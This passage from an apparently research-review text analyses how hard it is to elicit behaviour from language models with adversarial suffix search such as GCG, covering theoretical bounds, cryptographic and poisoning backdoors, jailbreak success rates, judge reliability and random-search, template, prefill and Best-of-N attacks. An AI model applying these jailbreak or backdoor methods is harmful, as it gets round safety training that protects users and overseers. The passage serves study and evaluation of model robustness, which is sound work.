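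$$(7/8)^{300}\approx4\times10^{-18}.$$

There are about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, and on average about five trillion of them satisfy such a formula, so a blind search would need on the order of $10^{17}$ tries to find one. A much better approach is to pick one of the shortest remaining clauses at random, make one of its terms true, simplify the formula and repeat. Each attempt takes at most 100 of these steps. *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* (Hajiaghayi and Sorkin, 2003) reports that earlier researchers used this rule to prove that large random formulas typically have solutions up to a density of 3.003. Every proof of this kind at the time worked by analysing an algorithm, so it also provided a way to look for solutions.

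Random 3-SAT at low density is therefore a natural example of solutions that are extremely rare but easy to find. It also shows how much the choice of distribution matters. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) recounts that in the 1980s some computer scientists suspected that all NP-complete problems were easy on average and that hard instances were difficult to find, partly because of results on formulas whose clauses included each term with a fixed probability. Researchers later found hard formulas close to the critical density by using clauses of exactly three terms. The models and requests in GCG's 2023 tests could be similarly unrepresentative.

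### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on what short prompts can do. The theorem covers prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's. For instance, the limit could be the square root of the answer's length, or 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000. For a single query $x$ and answer $y$, they show that for every $\epsilon>0$ there is an answer length beyond which no such prompt changes the loss per token by more than $\epsilon$:

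$$\frac{|\mathcal{L}(P\oplus x,y)-\mathcal{L}(x,y)|}{\text{len}(y)+1}\le\epsilon.$$

A longer answer dilutes the influence of a short prompt, because each prediction draws on all the text so far and any one token can affect it only by a bounded amount.

The paper's informal summary is that a model that fails a long task without a prompt will, "with high probability", also fail it with a short one. The formal theorem contains no probability or distribution, and holds for every task with long enough answers and every prompt within the length limit. "High probability" may refer to the model's random sampling of tokens, since a high loss means that a sampled output rarely matches the answer. Either way, the theorem does not describe typical prompts, tasks or models.

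The theorem is also a weak constraint on suffix search, because a small change per token can add up to a large one. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a prompt could lower the total loss of a 1,000-token answer by 100, which would make the answer about $10^{43}$ times as probable. The length at which the theorem takes effect depends on the model, and it could be far greater than the length of any real answer, because the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the model's internal vectors and weights. GCG's targets are also short, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a short prompt can strongly affect the beginning of an output.

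Their experiment doesn't show whether the models needed longer prompts. They gave four models 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Without a prompt, the models solved 12, 19, 30 and 59 problems on the first attempt, and the instruction "Please provide a strict proof step by step" left all four numbers unchanged. Prompts about a tenth as long as the solution raised them to 42, 72, 75 and 84. But these prompts contained the core idea of the solution, so they differed from the short instruction in content as well as length. A search might also have found a better short prompt than this fixed instruction.

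### What counting rules out

The earlier count, in which 20-token suffixes were too few to reach most 21-token texts, works for any lengths and for every model, trained or not. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a fixed context, the share of all $T$-token texts that some suffix of $k$ tokens can reach under greedy decoding is at most

$$\frac{V^k}{V^T}=V^{k-T}.$$

For $V=32{,}000$, $k=10$ and $T=16$, this is $32{,}000^{-6}$, or about $10^{-27}$. Including suffixes shorter than ten tokens barely raises the figure, because there is only about one of them for every 32,000 ten-token suffixes.

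Yu and colleagues use a version of this argument that also works without greedy decoding. After a given prompt, at most $e^\alpha$ answers can have a loss of $\alpha$ or less, because each has a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$ and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The reachable share is then at most $e^\alpha V^{k-T}$. If a suffix counts as successful when it gives the target a probability of at least $10^{-15}$, each suffix could succeed for up to $10^{15}$ targets, but the reachable share of 16-token texts would still be at most about $10^{-12}$.

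These numbers are weaker evidence that elicitation is hard than they seem, because almost all of the strings counted are gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that about 20 of the 32,000 tokens would sensibly continue a text at any point. There would then be $20^{16}$, or about $7\times10^{20}$, fluent texts of 16 tokens, out of about $10^{72}$ strings of that length. There are about $10^{45}$ suffixes of ten tokens, or more than $10^{24}$ for every fluent text, so the bound allows all the fluent texts to be reachable. Fluent texts would outnumber the suffixes only at lengths of 35 tokens or more, where some of them would have to be out of reach.

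Training also makes fluent text more probable, so a trained model doesn't spread its outputs evenly over all strings. And when a tester wants a behaviour instead of an exact sentence, many different texts count as success, and only one of them has to be reachable. The bound is most informative about long, arbitrary strings such as random codes. Even for those, it limits which strings are reachable but doesn't show how much computation a search takes.

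### Building hard instances on purpose

Cryptography can be used to build models for which a working input exists but nobody without a secret key can find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a mechanism in the classifier, called a backdoor, and can then tell customers how to get an application approved by changing a few minor digits.

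One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is computationally infeasible for someone who can only query the two classifiers to find even one input on which they differ. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

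GCG requires the model's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate backdoor construction that withstands inspection even by someone who has them. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that uses randomly drawn numbers. The malicious trainer runs the standard algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the result apart from a clean model is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction works for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

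Such a backdoor could turn a perfectly robust classifier into one where every input could be slightly altered to change the output, and no efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart. The construction would need a training method that produces robust classifiers. But an auditor who finds no weakness, even with full access to the weights, can't always conclude that there is none.

Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in 2024. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes their method as compiling cryptographic functions directly into the weights. Draguns and colleagues claim that even someone with full access to the model can't elicit the hidden behaviour.

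An invented example shows why a search like GCG would fail on a model of this kind. Suppose a model writes "The Moon orbits Mars." only if the SHA-256 hash of the last 20 tokens of the prompt equals a stored 256-bit value. If the hash behaves like a random function, about $10^{13}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes work. But if the rest of the network receives only the result of the comparison, every failing suffix gives the same loss, so the loss can't guide the search. As in the invented model B, many suffixes work, but the chance that 256,000 evaluations include one of them is about 2 in $10^{72}$.

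### Whether ordinary training could do the same

People deliberately wrote these backdoors into the models. Kaneko asks whether someone could get the same protection just by adding examples to the training data. A secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker adds examples that pair triggers with a planted reply and other inputs with normal replies. The model gets information about the rule only from these examples.

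Kaneko proves that the protection is impossible here. Let $S$ be the set of examples, and let $B$ equal 1 when the trained model gives the planted reply. If training succeeds, the model gives that reply to nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs. The combined procedure

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

then predicts, for a new input $x$, whether the rule counts it as a trigger. In other words, training has learned the rule from the examples. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule, training can't install it. If training can install it, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule.

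*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related result about a defender who has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this efficiently if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. The defender can't do it efficiently for the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming that a strong form of program scrambling is possible. The attacker here chooses the function directly, whereas Kaneko's attacker can only supply examples.

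Kaneko tested the prediction on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two kinds of secret rule to decide which sequences were triggers. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and counted the sequence as a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives the ranges over the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance.

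| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new sequences | Defender's accuracy on new sequences | Attacker's accuracy on training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. This supports the theorem, although 16 numbers are too few for real cryptographic security. The rule was hard for gradient-based training in particular.

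Kaneko states that these results concern recovering the whole rule, which is a different task from eliciting the planted reply once. In the experiment with the hard rule, the models gave the planted reply to between 8% and 30% of new sequences, at nearly the same rate for triggers and non-triggers. Someone who typed in random sequences, knowing nothing about the rule, would have elicited the reply within about a dozen tries on average, even from the model least prone to it.

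Conversely, training can install a rule whose trigger is hard to find. Suppose the rule is that the input contains one particular 20-token phrase. A defender with examples can read the phrase off them, but a tester without examples has to find it among $10^{90}$ candidates, unless the loss happens to slope towards it. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has examples from the start, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide them. So the theorem doesn't rule out that ordinary training produces triggers that are hard to find, and only experiments with planted triggers can show how often it does.

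### What an average-case theorem would have to specify

A theorem about typical difficulty would need to specify several things that a worst-case theorem can leave open. Random 3-SAT is a useful example because researchers who study it have made these choices explicitly.

| Choice | Random 3-SAT | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of cases | clauses drawn at random from all possible ones | a distribution over trained models, behaviours and surrounding text |
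| What grows | the number of variables, at a fixed density | model size, suffix length or target length |
| Success | values that make every clause true | an exact output, a loss below some limit, or a judge's approval |
| What the algorithm receives | the whole formula | the weights, or only the outputs |

The theorem would also have to state which errors it permits. *Average-Case Complexity* distinguishes heuristic algorithms, which may be wrong on a small share of cases, from errorless ones, which may give up on some cases but must never be wrong. For random formulas away from the critical density, a heuristic algorithm can simply answer "satisfiable" below that density and "unsatisfiable" above it, without looking at the formula. An errorless algorithm has to justify its answer. A tester would learn little from a procedure that always says a working prompt exists, even if it is usually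 right. A useful procedure would produce the prompt or prove that none exists.

To prove that elicitation is typically easy, one would have to show that the success curve $S_A(b)$ comes close to 1 at a modest budget $b$ for some search $A$. Proving that it is typically hard would require showing that the curve stays low for every efficient search, including those that nobody has invented.

None of the theorems in this section shows whether typical cases are hard for trained language models. Yu and colleagues' result covers all transformers and specifies no probability distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove hardness for randomly drawn secrets, but only in models that a malicious trainer has tampered with. Kaneko draws the inputs at random but lets the attacker choose the rule.

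The distribution over trained models is probably the biggest obstacle. A random formula takes one line to define, while a trained model depends on a huge collection of text, people's ratings and many engineering decisions. Even with the simple definition, progress on random 3-SAT has been slow. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin's 2003 proof that random formulas typically have solutions works only up to a density of 3.52, while solutions appear to vanish at about 4.27.

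## Success rates on safety-trained models

Evidence about typical trained models therefore has to come from experiments. In the best-known ones, from 2023, Zou and colleagues ran GCG against two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their benchmark, AdvBench, contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, and the tests on single targets used the first 100 of each.

### The 2023 results

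The tests on exact strings and single requests used the set-up described earlier. A reply to a request counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, which a person sometimes had to judge. In a further test, Zou and colleagues used the search to fit one suffix to 25 requests at once, then tried that suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. The table compares the success rates of GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, in percent.

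| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | Shared suffix, 25 requests in the search | Shared suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
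| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

How much the search method matters depends on the model and the task. On single requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time, which left GCG almost no room to do better. GCG did much better than AutoPrompt at eliciting exact strings and on every test with Llama 2.

GCG succeeded less often against Llama 2 than against Vicuna on every measure. When it targeted a single string or request, it failed against Llama 2 more than 40% of the time. The shared-suffix results help interpret those failures.

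### One suffix for many requests

On Llama 2, the shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes fitted to single requests worked on only 56%. This is odd, because a suffix for one request has fewer conditions to meet. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on request $i$, then

$$\min_x\mathcal{L}_i(x)\le\mathcal{L}_i(x_{\text{shared}}),$$

so a search that always found the best suffix could never end with a higher loss than the shared suffix gives.

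The two figures come from different lists of requests, but easier requests probably don't explain the difference, since they should have helped AutoPrompt too, and its rate fell from 45% to 35%. The shared search also used more computation, up to 6.4 million model runs compared with 256,000 for a single request, because it ran each candidate on up to 25 requests. The 84% also comes from a single suffix, so a lucky run could account for much of it.

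Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, compared individually fitted suffixes with the best single suffix on the same requests. They fitted a GCG suffix to each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on the requests they were fitted to 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On the newer Llama 3, these rates were 2% and 18%.

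Choosing the best of 50 suffixes after seeing the scores exaggerates how well that suffix would do on new requests, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that working suffixes existed. For Llama 2, at least 44 of the 50 requests had a working suffix, and the direct search found one for only 17. At least 27 of its 33 failures therefore came from the search or its objective, not from the lack of a working suffix. For Llama 3, only 8 of the 49 failures can be explained this way.

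Huang and colleagues give three reasons for the pattern and some evidence for each. First, GCG's results vary a lot between runs, which they confirmed by repeating the search with ten random seeds. Second, some requests consistently produce better suffixes than others. Third, the fixed opening that GCG aims for may be a poor target for a given request, so the search may do better when run on a different request. On average, a suffix picked at random from the 50 succeeded more often than the suffix fitted to the request.

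A suffix that works on most unseen requests probably acts on something the refusals have in common, since it can't be steering the model towards one particular answer.

### What an affirmative opening elicits

The common factor may be the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. When given their 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

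Qi and colleagues then tested how much a refusal at the start of a reply reduces harmful output by itself. The Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look fairly safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat model with the base model token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two models' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

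Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, and $h_1$ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Training can push this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second alone. For example, suppose a model gives a compliant opening a probability of 1 in 100,000 but, once the opening is in place, completes the answer nine times in ten. A search then has to overcome a loss of about 11.5 to get the opening, and the other 300 tokens follow almost for free.

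GCG's usual objective fits this weakness closely, because its target is only the opening of a compliant reply. The 99% and 56% success rates on single requests therefore measure how easily a search can reverse a choice that the model makes in its first few tokens. The rest of the answer draws on abilities that the model acquired in pretraining and that safety training left mostly intact. This supports the easy-target explanation for these requests, but gives little reason to expect a search to work as easily for a behaviour that the model wouldn't continue on its own.

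The exact-string results aren't open to the same objection, since the model had to write every token of the string.

A harmful opening also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues placed the first tokens of a harmful answer at the start of Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply and let it continue. With 5 tokens, 42.1% of the replies were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% were. The rate may be higher after a successful suffix search, because the suffix stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the reply. Still, a low loss on the opening is weaker evidence of a successful attack than a complete harmful answer.

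To test whether shallow training causes the vulnerability, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply were already supplied, the harmful rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own list of requests.

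The smaller drop for GCG has two possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't distinguish. Some suffixes may do more than produce an opening, so they still work on a model that can recover from a bad start. Or the extra training may have defeated specifically the objective GCG used here, in which case a search that targeted later parts of the answer would do better.

Developers can now extend the effect of safety training much further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training on three models. The staged method suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, and made the models more resistant to having harmful tokens placed at the start of their replies.

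### How scoring moves the rate

A reply that opens compliantly may contain nothing harmful, so a judge has to assess the full reply, and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate severalfold. A common shortcut is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count a success if none appears. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this check with the verdict of GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same attacks in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. On a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, GCG's success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

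In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They scored eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests in three ways: with a phrase check, with a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and with a Qwen3 model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. They ran GCG for 250 steps, half the original number. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the plain request and then with the GCG suffix.

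| Model | Phrase check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 → 34 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 30 → 90 | 4 → 36 | 24 → 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 → 74 | 0 → 24 | 0 → 28 |

On Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge counted 12 of the 50 requests as successes without the suffix and 17 with it, so by that measure GCG added only five. Plain requests probably succeeded less often in the 2023 setup, where a weak method like GBDA reached only 4%, but a study that doesn't report their success rate can't show how much of its own rate comes from the attack.

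Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, and disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong. The source of the error is clear for one attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% by the phrase check and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

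Judges can also miss real successes. Huang and colleagues report that automatic judges overlook harmful replies in foreign languages or in code, and that the judges missed successes two to three times as often for one of the team's own attacks as for older attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods, all built on the same underlying model, with human labels and finds that their agreement with people varied widely. Methods that used a single overall verdict tended to do worse than those that split the question into parts, and replies that neither refused nor clearly answered were the hardest to classify.

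Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a success. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks across many models, counts any clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, even a malicious program with a bug in it, because the aim is to measure a model's safety separately from its competence. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) instead score whether the reply contains useful harmful information. They found that earlier scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement, partly because attacks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

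HarmBench's standard is the right one for testing whether a model will abandon its refusals. When the aim is to measure what the model can do, the result may be an underestimate, because a successful suffix may itself lower the quality of the answer. Studies also use different judges, prompt lists and settings, and published success rates for GCG on Llama 2's 7B chat model range from 4% to 88%.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times without an attack suffix, using random sampling instead of greedy decoding. For half the requests, the Qwen3 judge labeled at least one reply harmful. This would be expected if a typical request drew a harmful reply about once in 150 tries. Some of these labels may be wrong, since the judge had 100 chances to err on each request. If most are correct, though, the suffix search on many of these requests only had to make an uncommon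 reply the most likely one.

### Larger models

Rates on newer and larger models are often much lower. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on their half-billion-parameter model, 39.9% on a one-billion-parameter model and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models have a more complicated loss surface, which makes good suffixes harder to find.

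The experiment can't isolate the effect of model size, because the three models come from three developers with different training methods, and GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the other two, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each run also made only 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100 candidates), less than a tenth of the original budget. The success rate also varied with the type of request, and on GPT-OSS-20B it was 12.3% for harmful code, about three times as high as on AdvBench.

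Comparisons within one model family are more informative, and they give a different result. *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within any of six families, using models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and four attack methods. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods matter far more than size. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had also found large differences between models of similar size in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They ran a GCG attack with 513,000 evaluations and tested it on five models with six or seven billion parameters. The success rate ranged from 4% on ChatGLM-6B to 96% on Guanaco-7B. They had optimised the suffixes on only two of the five models, so poor transfer explains part of the gap.

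*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), from FAR.AI, is the most systematic study of how model size affects vulnerability to attack. It covers models from about eight million to 14 billion parameters. Most of its tests used classifiers, such as spam detectors, because an attack on a classifier clearly succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest, but on spam it rose over part of the range, as model size grew more than fiftyfold.

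The pattern was clearer for refusals. Howe and colleagues attacked the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and each larger model resisted GCG better than the one before. They attribute this to safety training, because in separate experiments larger models needed fewer rounds of training on attacked examples to reach the same robustness. Before any attack, the smallest model refused about 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues counted only the requests that a model had refused at first.

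These results need not conflict with *HarmBench*. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and much of the FAR.AI trend could come from the smallest models, on which safety training has less effect. In both studies, size seems to matter mainly because it affects how well safety training works, and a developer can change that without changing the size.

Howe and colleagues also measured how success grows with the attacker's computation. It rose smoothly on models of every size, with and without defences, so a low success rate at a small computing budget may rise with a larger one. Larger models always took more operations to attack. The number of search steps needed rose with model size in Pythia, an older family, but stayed about the same across sizes of Qwen2.5, which agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' curves for that family.

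### Models trained to resist GCG

Developers can also train a model on the attack itself. *HarmBench* kept a pool of 180 suffixes, updated them with a few GCG steps as training went on, and trained the model to refuse requests that included them. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, and the search could no longer reach a low loss. The protection was weaker against attacks that work differently, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request.

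Howe and colleagues saw a similar effect on their classifiers. Five rounds of training on attacked examples cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. The attacker could raise it again with more computation. On the spam task, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation spent on search each time the defender doubled the computation spent on training. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that large enough models might favour the defender. No model trained against suffixes reliably resisted attack strings placed at the start of the prompt.

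A low success rate for GCG on a hardened model can also reflect GCG's objective. Huang and colleagues kept the search but changed the objective when they attacked Llama 3, and the success rate rose from 2% to 58% when each request had its own suffix. They chose the new objective's settings using these results, so 58% is somewhat optimistic, but that doesn't explain such a large increase.

They also report results for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's internal activations to interrupt harmful output. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of the behaviours, and an attack with a changed objective succeeded on 25%. The first figure comes from an earlier paper and the second attack also used a different search, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the objective. Still, a tester who had stopped after GCG would have greatly overestimated how hard this model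 was to elicit.

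## Search without gradients, and blind sampling

GCG ranks token swaps by a gradient, computes the exact loss for a batch of them, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. Researchers have since tested attacks that leave out some or all of these parts. If a search still succeeds without the gradient, the exact loss is enough to guide it. Working prompts are common if random sampling finds them without using the loss.

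### Random swaps in place of the gradient

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) replaces GCG's gradient shortlist with random sampling. At each step, the search makes 1,024 copies of the current suffix, randomly swaps a token in each, and continues from the copy with the lowest loss. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

The simplest version of this search did about as well as GCG on Llama 2 7B. With 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 evaluations per request, the random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). This comparison covers only one evaluation budget, so the gradient may still save evaluations early in a run. But the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that the gradient ranks shortlisted tokens poorly, and it suggests that most of GCG's success comes from checking the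 exact loss.

Random swaps can only work if improvements are easy to find by chance. A 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and each step tests 1,024 of them. If about 430 of the 640,000 lower the loss, a step has an even chance of testing at least one of those. A search that keeps descending therefore usually has hundreds of improving swaps available, unlike in the isolated landscape, where no swap helps until one solves the whole problem. But comparing random with gradient-guided search doesn't show whether working suffixes are common, because both searches follow the loss.

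Nurlanov and colleagues then made three additions to the random search:

- A stricter loss heavily penalises every target token after the first one that greedy decoding gets wrong, so the search has to fix the start of the target before the rest counts.
- The search stores every suffix it tests. At the end, it picks 100 of them, and a classifier judges the model's full reply to each.
- The final attack tries several of the approved suffixes and counts the request as a success if any of them works.

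| Method on Llama 2 7B | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5 |
| Random search, simplest version | 42 ± 4 |
| Random search with all three additions | 80 ± 2 |
| All additions except the stricter loss | 77 ± 1 |
| All additions except the several final tries | 78 ± 3 |

Leaving out either the stricter loss or the extra tries lowers success by only two or three points, so choosing among stored candidates accounts for most of the rise from 42% to 80%. The suffix with the lowest loss is often not the one that works. Nurlanov and colleagues print a Llama 2 reply that opens with "Sure" and refuses in the same sentence. The suffixes with the lowest losses also tend to be near-copies of each other that fail together. The search therefore takes half of its 100 candidates from the lowest losses and half from randomly chosen steps of the run, which raised success in the classifier's check from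 about 78% to 86%.

For more than a third of the requests, then, the simple version failed because it kept the wrong suffix, although the search had already tested one that worked. This matches what Huang and colleagues found when they tried each suffix on other requests. It also shows that working suffixes are fairly common among those with a low loss, since 100 stored candidates usually include at least one. That favours the account in which the loss slopes towards working suffixes, but the slope leads to a region where many suffixes work, and the loss doesn't identify which ones. The 80% isn't directly comparable with GCG's 45%, because GCG had no judge to choose among its candidates and would probably improve with one.

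The full method took an average of 12 steps to reach its first success on Vicuna, 61 on Llama 3 and 173 on Llama 2. At 1,024 evaluations per step, that is about 12,000, 62,000 and 177,000 evaluations. The spread across requests was nearly as large as these averages.

### Handwritten templates and warm starts

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) had earlier used a still simpler random search. It started from a 25-token suffix, changed a few adjacent tokens at random, and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". Each iteration tested one candidate. The search allowed up to ten restarts of at most 10,000 iterations each, but one was usually enough, so a typical request needed at most about a twenty-fifth of GCG's budget. The attack succeeded on all 50 of the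 AdvBench requests tested, against Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only its highest score counted as success.

However, a handwritten template helped the search a lot. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed each request and suffix inside this template, a set of rules about how to answer that they had tuned one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On that model, the template succeeded on every request without any suffix search. On Gemma 7B, the template and random search together already had a high success rate.

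The Llama models also needed a warm start. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the search on an easier request first, then started the harder ones from the resulting suffix, which they describe as the key element on these models. A warm start can only help if suffixes that work for different requests have something in common, which fits the earlier evidence that one suffix can work on most requests.

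The 100% therefore reflects a person's skill at writing prompts as well as the search. Without a template or a warm start, the simplest search by Nurlanov and colleagues reached 42% on Llama 2 7B with a larger budget, although the two teams used different requests and judges. The template changes the context $c$ around the suffix, which makes the success curve $S_A(b)$ rise much earlier.

Templates also mattered for the model that *HarmBench* trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of behaviours, but Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on all 50 requests using random search and a different template, which included an example of unsafe behaviour to imitate. The low GCG rate therefore showed resistance to one style of prompt.

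Andriushchenko and colleagues needed no search for most of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's reply, so the researchers combined the template with a compliant opening and again reported a 100% success rate, though the GPT-4 judge gave several false positives on Claude 2.1. This adds support to the easy-target explanation for requests of this kind, since supplying the opening had the same effect as a suffix search.

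### Random changes with no feedback

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) also removed the loss in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They took 450 harmful prompts, made 25 randomly altered copies of each, and ran every copy through the model once under greedy decoding. They did not use the results from one copy to choose the next. Some copies had about 5% of their characters replaced or deleted, or about that many new ones added. Others had a random string, also about 5% of the prompt's length, inserted before, after or inside the prompt.

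A single compliant reply out of 25 might be a judge's mistake, so Vega and colleagues required a minimum share of compliant replies. They set this minimum for each type of change using 1,220 human-labelled examples. Changing individual characters raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on nearly all models, and by up to 21 points on the safety-trained ones. Inserting strings helped less, sometimes half as much or less. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes disrupt how the model splits the request into tokens, so the text keeps its meaning but looks unlike anything in the safety training.

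These gains are small, but they imply fairly high densities. A gain of 10 points from 25 tries would follow if every refused request had about a 0.4% chance of working per altered copy, or if a tenth of the requests had a chance of 10% or more. A gain of 5 points would need an average chance of about 0.2%. Blind sampling with GCG's budget of 256,000 tries needs a chance of only 2.7 in a million per try for even odds of success, so a gradient would have been unnecessary for the requests that succeeded. But most of the requests that a model refused at first still failed after 25 tries, and 25 tries are too few to distinguish a density of one in 10,000 from zero.

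The inserted suffix is the change that most resembles a blind draw from the space GCG searches, but at 5% of the prompt's length, it has only ten characters for a 200-character request. As random suffixes grew to about 25 characters, the *HarmBench* model trained against GCG refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Its training had apparently taught it to treat gibberish after a request as a reason to refuse. A developer can therefore reduce the share of random suffixes that work without making the model better at recognising harm.

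### Best-of-N sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used the same idea with up to 10,000 copies of each request. They scrambled letters, changed capitalisation at random and added character noise, then sampled one reply to each copy at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. They stopped when an automatic judge flagged a reply as harmful or the copies ran out, and people reviewed every flagged reply.

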